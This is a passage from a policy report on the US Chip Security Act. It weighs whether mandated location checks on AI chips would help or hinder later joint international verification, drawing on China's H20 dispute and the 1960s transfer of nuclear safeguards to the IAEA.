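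A careful buyer would anticipate this in 2027, because the Secretary can add requirements without the consent of the buyer or its government. The duty to consider confidentiality and cybersecurity would give the buyer some protection, but the Secretary would still make the decision. The buyer might therefore prefer a supplier whose chips cannot report anything, even if the American chips are better and the present check is harmless.

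For this buyer, the date limit and the clause on physical changes make the first round of checks less likely to contain anything unexpected. They give little assurance about later rounds, because the date limit doesn't apply to those and the clause is not a ban.

Governments negotiating a limit on AI training would want chips that can do more than report their location. If they reached an agreement in 2031 and chips could already sign claims about their workloads, they could begin checking compliance within months, once they had agreed on the firmware. If chips could report only their location, governments would have to rely on inspectors and attached devices, or wait for new chips. The agreement might also be harder to reach, since neither side would want to accept a limit years before it could check the other's compliance.

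A designer could reduce the conflict by having the chip sign only the kinds of claim on a published list, and accept an addition to the list only if both the vendor and the host country's government had signed it. The bank in Kuala Lumpur could then buy a chip capable of workload verification, knowing that the US government could not switch that feature on alone. If Malaysia later joined an agreement on AI training, it could approve the new claims without replacing the chips.

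Under this arrangement, American officials could not respond quickly to a new smuggling method if they needed Malaysia's approval first, though they could exempt security fixes. China would still worry about functions hidden in the hardware. The June text would allow Commerce to accept such a design, but it does not give host governments a say in later changes. Malaysia would have to obtain one in an agreement with the United States, preferably before its companies had bought most of their chips.

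## Does a national mandate help or hinder a joint one?

Most clauses of the Chip Security Act would not prevent other governments from taking part in the checks, but passing the law could change how willing and able they are to do so. An American mandate might produce a working system that several governments could later run together, but it might also convince China that American chips are untrustworthy, whoever runs the checks.

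### The case for building first

The optimistic argument has three premises:

- If Washington requires location checks, companies will build them and test them on a large scale.
- An agreement between governments would need much the same machinery.
- The United States could share control of that machinery later.

The Act's sponsors think a mandate would get verification technology built, and Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool gives that view some support. Members of a working group at the Institute for Security and Technology thought that location checks could quickly become more precise and robust if major vendors invested modest sums in production-grade versions. A mandate would give vendors a reason to invest. But it would lead to little new technology if the Commerce Department accepted company attestations. Nvidia has also expanded Fleet Intelligence without a mandate, though one was under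 consideration.

Baker and colleagues come closest to the premise that a national mandate and a joint one could share machinery. They argue that governments could keep the same infrastructure for checking signed statements as their rules changed, and Rehman makes a similar point about the Act's record of chips. Allies could reuse almost all of a national scheme, but rivals would want inspectors, jointly built monitors or better-protected device keys, which an anti-smuggling scheme would not supply.

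Even rival governments could use the operating experience from a national mandate. Before accusing each other of cheating, they would need to know how often honestly run chips fail to reply, and only a large scheme could measure that. If maintenance or network faults kept 0.5 percent of chips from replying on an average day, a scheme covering 100,000 honestly run chips would produce 500 false alarms a day.

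The premise that control can be shared later is an inference based partly on Baker and colleagues' suggestion that the power to approve firmware could move to another party. The Act's sponsors have not promised to share control, and every version leaves the main decisions to the Commerce Secretary.

### The case that a mandate breeds distrust

The pessimistic argument has four premises:

- American politicians present location checks as a way to keep chips out of China.
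- Chinese officials conclude that American chips may contain functions that work against their owners.
- Buyers in China, and perhaps elsewhere, turn to other suppliers.
- The distrust continues even if an international body takes over the checks.

The sponsors' statements show that the checks are aimed at China. Nvidia is the main proponent of the next two premises. In 2025 it warned that built-in controls would "fracture trust in U.S. technology". In its August 2026 quarterly filing, it told investors that draft bills had already hurt its business without becoming law, giving the H20 as its example (Nvidia, 2026). Nvidia has a commercial motive to blame bills it dislikes, but securities law penalises companies for misleading investors.

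Transformer describes a broader version of the argument, in which the mandate could drive any foreign government that distrusts tracked chips, not only China's, away from American technology and make the tracking pointless. The Institute for Security and Technology warns of a related risk from customer checks and other conditions on chip sales. It says each added layer of monitoring can give a country a reason to rely on its own computing, and so shorten the time American firms have influence there.

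None of these sources discusses what would happen if several governments later took over the checks, so the claim that distrust would continue afterward is also an inference. It is the inference that matters most for joint use, because if distrust faded once the US government gave up sole control, the mandate would have delayed an agreement without preventing it.

### What China alleged about the H20

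China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned Nvidia on 31 July 2025 to explain "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. The United States had lifted its block on sales of the chip about two weeks earlier.

The regulator gave two grounds, according to the English translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025). It said that American lawmakers had called for exported chips to have tracking features, and that American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. Export Compliance Daily's *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips* (2025) described the remark about lawmakers as an apparent reference to the Chip Security Act.

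Neither ground is evidence that the H20 contained a tracking or shutdown function. The statement identified no flaw in the chip and asked Nvidia for an explanation and supporting documents. The bill also gave little basis for the part about shutdown. A text dated 15 July included the drafters' clause on kill switches, though Chinese officials may not have seen that text.

Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*). That could be true of a chip that also answers timed pings, so the reply did not settle whether somebody could use the chip's device key to locate it.

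### What happened to H20 sales

A summons is not a penalty under Chinese law, and Geopolitechs put the likely maximum fine for a company at 500,000 yuan, about $70,000. The main pressure came through informal notices, which Chinese authorities had been sending for several weeks by 12 August, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The notices discouraged the H20 most strongly for government and national security work. The regulator told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop new orders until a national security review was complete, according to Financial Times reporting relayed in Engadget's *China reportedly discouraged purchase of NVIDIA AI chips*.

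*Nvidia earnings beat Wall Street's sky-high expectations* (Paoli, 2025) noted that Nvidia had no H20 sales to customers in China in the quarter it reported that August. This widely reported figure does not measure the effect of the summons, because the quarter ended on 27 July, four days earlier. The American block had covered most of that quarter.

Nvidia had expected to sell hundreds of thousands more H20s in China, but TrendForce reports that the chip brought in only about $50 million in the next quarter. If an H20 cost about $12,000, that was roughly 4,000 chips. In a later filing, Nvidia attributes the shortfall to the Chinese government, which restricted the sales after Washington had granted licences. Beijing clearly stopped most of the trade, but it is less clear why.

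### Other reasons Beijing had

The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were reacting to an insult by the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. On 15 July 2025 he had spoken of getting Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, a word with painful associations in a country that fought two wars over opium. Notebookcheck dates the regulator's guidance against H20 orders to within a week of the remark, which would place it before both the AI Action Plan and the summons. But the same sentence in Notebookcheck also mentions the summons, which came 16 days after the remark, so the date is uncertain.

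China also wanted to build up its own chipmakers. Tom's Hardware reports that the government had told domestic data centres to buy at least half their AI chips from Chinese suppliers. The Ministry of State Security had recommended domestic chips for sensitive posts on 21 July, in a warning about backdoors in foreign products. Industrial policy and security worries both favoured Chinese chips, so it is hard to tell from the purchases which mattered more.

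China had acted against an American chipmaker on security grounds before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act. Its regulator opened a review of the memory-chip maker Micron in March 2023 and failed it seven weeks later. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products. In a separate antitrust case, Chinese officials made a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese customers by selling them weaker chips, which it did to comply with American export controls.

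H200 sales are a better test of the distrust argument because the Act came closer to passing while Nvidia was trying to sell the chips. If fear of tracking had been Beijing's main motive, it should have become stricter as the bill advanced, but China began to admit some H200s case by case in the summer of 2026. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of their licensed chips outside the mainland. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, almost 50 times its H20 sales there a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

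Chinese buyers had more reason to want the stronger H200, though, and Beijing had more reason to relent. The opening was also brief. In November Nvidia said it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. AsiaOne, which carried the Reuters report, linked the restrictions to Beijing's wish to depend less on American technology, and reported that some 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland.

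The tracking proposals probably gave Chinese officials a convenient public reason for a policy they already largely favoured. They may also have caused real concern, especially about government use, which the notices discouraged most strongly. The episode supports the premise that a proposal alone can provoke suspicion, but it is weak evidence that tracking proposals caused most of the lost sales.

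Sales are also a poor measure of the trust that mutual verification would need. ByteDance can use an H200 profitably without trusting the data it reports about itself, but Chinese officials checking an American data centre by ping would have to trust signed replies from the chips there. Because nobody can rule out hidden functions in a finished chip, careful officials would doubt those replies even if Congress had never proposed a mandate. The mandate's additional harm would be mostly political, since it could make Chinese leaders less willing to negotiate or make an agreement harder for them to defend at home.

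### The nuclear precedent

The idea that control can be shared later has a historical parallel. From 1955 the United States exported research reactors and nuclear fuel under bilateral agreements in which each recipient promised not to use them for weapons and allowed American inspectors to check. During the 1960s the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, took over much of this inspection work.

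In an early case, the Japanese and American governments signed an agreement with the IAEA on 23 September 1963 for the agency to apply its safeguards (inspections and accounting rules) to their existing bilateral agreement. It was due to take effect that November, according to the IAEA's *The Text of the Agreement for the Application of Safeguards* (1963). The parties extended it in 1968 and followed it with a fuller arrangement, published as the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Transfer Agreement*.

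Other countries followed. At a mid-1960s hearing, the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear policy, heard that the United States and six other nations had amended their agreements the year before to permit a transfer. A proposed amendment to Israel's agreement would have extended it to April 1975 and provided for negotiations with the IAEA.

The IAEA took over inspections, while the recipient's promise stayed in force. The United States remained the supplier and a party to the agreement. In such arrangements it generally suspended its own inspection rights while the agency's safeguards applied, and could use them again if those safeguards lapsed. Washington gave up little, which helps explain why it was willing to hand over inspections.

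Recipients needed more persuading. Kennedy administration officials debated from 1961 to 1963 whether to coerce them, and decided to generally rely on persuasion because many governments had misgivings about IAEA inspections. Western suppliers also spent years trying to agree on a common position. Their main disagreement, over how intrusive the inspections should be, was another form of the limited disclosure problem.

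A few American concessions made the system easier to accept. In 1962 the United States put several of its own reactors under IAEA safeguards. It later offered a much larger number of civilian plants, though it excluded activities of direct national security significance and could withdraw a plant from the list. This partial reciprocity was enough for allies such as Japan. The IAEA was also an international body, and recipient countries had a voice in its decisions. The Soviet Union had earlier opposed IAEA safeguards, but it had a seat on the board that provisionally approved a revised safeguards system without dissent in February 1965.

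### How chips differ from reactors

| | Nuclear exports in the 1960s | AI chips under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| What the checker examines | Reactors and fuel at known sites | Large numbers of chips that owners can resell |
| Source of the evidence | Inspectors' own measurements and the site's accounts | Audits, company statements or signed replies |
| The rule | The recipient will not use the exports for weapons | The chip has not gone illegally to a destination of concern |
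| Whose conduct is in question | The recipient's | Mainly that of smugglers supplying China |
| Body ready to take over | The IAEA | None |

An IAEA inspector could weigh fuel and compare the weight with the plant's records without relying on the American company that built the reactor. Malaysian or international inspectors could take over on-site chip audits just as easily, because they can read serial numbers as well as American inspectors can. Ping-based checks would be harder to transfer, because a new operator would still depend on Nvidia's keys and firmware.

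Another obstacle is that the test in the June 2026 text depends on American law, so governments would need to agree on a neutral rule before an international inspector could take over. Japan's promise not to make weapons with American fuel, by contrast, meant the same thing whether an American or an IAEA official checked it.

The transfer with Japan came eight years after the first American agreements. If Commerce imposed its requirement in December 2027 and the same interval applied, control would pass to a joint body around the end of 2035. Most chips sold under the first rule would be out of use by then if they lasted about five years. An eight-year delay would give designers time to put better keys into new chips, but it would be too long for governments that wanted to limit AI training soon.

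The precedent is good evidence that allies can turn American checks into joint ones if the legal texts allow it and a trusted body exists. It is much weaker evidence that rivals can. The Soviet Union came to support a system that inspected other countries, but did not open its own weapons programme to it. When the two superpowers later inspected each other's missile sites under a 1987 treaty, they followed rules they had negotiated for the purpose rather than adopting an American inspection scheme.

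### The view that enforcement is reason enough

Some supporters of location checks want them regardless of either argument, because smuggling is a serious problem and BIS cannot watch every data centre. On this view, joint use would be at most a welcome extra, and China's objections would be no reason to stop, since the purpose is to deny China chips.

The Institute for Security and Technology's working group described location checks as a rough signal that would help officials decide which chips to investigate when some go silent or turn up in an unexpected country. The group accepted that smugglers could get around the checks, and that a precision of a few hundred miles would cause errors near borders. Its members were more cautious about monitoring what chips compute, which needs more data and raises greater privacy concerns. Governments that hoped to use the scheme for an agreement on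 AI training would want that kind of monitoring.

The case for enforcement depends on Washington continuing to restrict China's access to chips. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Transformer in 2025 that this context "may not exist for much longer". He was partly right, since the United States allowed H200 sales to China a few months later but still banned more advanced chips. In November 2026, BIS tightened its rules on shipments to Southeast Asia and on rented computing power. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, expected smuggling to continue because Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, were still banned and far better than anything made in China.

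Supporters of this view still have reason to care about other governments. BIS needs help from Malaysia or Singapore to inspect a site there after its chips stop responding, and host governments may help more if they share in the results. A scheme that served only American enforcement could therefore make that enforcement less effective.

### The view that joint use is unrealistic either way

A sceptic could reply that a national mandate neither helps nor hinders a joint scheme because a joint scheme will never exist. This argument is this report's own synthesis of doubts that analysts have raised about chip controls, not about joint location checks.

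Chips may not remain a useful point of control for long. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that developers increasingly improve AI through better algorithms and model design, so controls on hardware matter less over time. China is also trying to replace American chips. If most of its data centres used Huawei chips, a joint system built around Nvidia's device keys would cover few of the chips Washington wanted to check.

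Governments might also break their promises. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and notes that controls last only as long as Washington or Beijing is willing to maintain them. A European government might hesitate to build its own servers for a scheme that a later Commerce Secretary could abandon.

These doubts do not rule out joint use. Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result, but a developer with more chips can still train larger models with the same algorithms. Inspectors can count both Huawei's and Nvidia's chips. Chatham House itself draws nearly the opposite conclusion from American unpredictability. It recommends shared controls among allies because separate national rules leave gaps between countries. Its analysis is a better argument against relying on Washington alone than against joint operation. The sceptic's case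 is strongest against mutual verification between the United States and China, because neither government has yet agreed to let the other check its chips.

### Evidence that would decide between them

If the Act passes, Commerce's choice of mechanism would be an early test of the argument that a national mandate builds toward a joint one. A rule that most companies could satisfy with attestations would give partner governments almost nothing to reuse, but a published protocol, with firmware that responds to other governments' servers, would make later sharing much more plausible.

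Governments could directly and cheaply test whether a partner country can take over the timing of chips' replies. Malaysia and the United States could each ping the same few thousand chips in Johor for six months, then compare readings and try to explain every missing reply. The test would succeed if Malaysia got reliable results using only public keys and its own server. Nvidia would still vouch for the keys, so success would be weak evidence of what China would accept.

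The distrust argument is harder to test, because companies rarely explain why they reject a supplier. Researchers could compare orders from cloud companies abroad, which Nvidia now requires to use Fleet Intelligence, with orders from buyers outside the programme. But Nvidia announced the requirement on 30 November 2026, 11 days after BIS imposed new licence requirements in Southeast Asia, so a fall in orders there could be due to either change. Interviews with buyers, or a comparison with countries that the BIS rule does not cover, would be more convincing.

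China's own conduct would be the best evidence on whether its distrust lasts. If Chinese negotiators rejected a proposal for checks that also covered American data centres, used equipment both sides had inspected and named no country as the target, they would be objecting to more than American management. If they engaged with it, the H20 dispute would look more like one over who runs the checks. Beijing could also publish what Nvidia submitted after the summons and what its engineers found in the chip. A documented hidden function would greatly strengthen the case for distrust, and a clean result would weaken it, though Chinese officials could still worry about the next chip.
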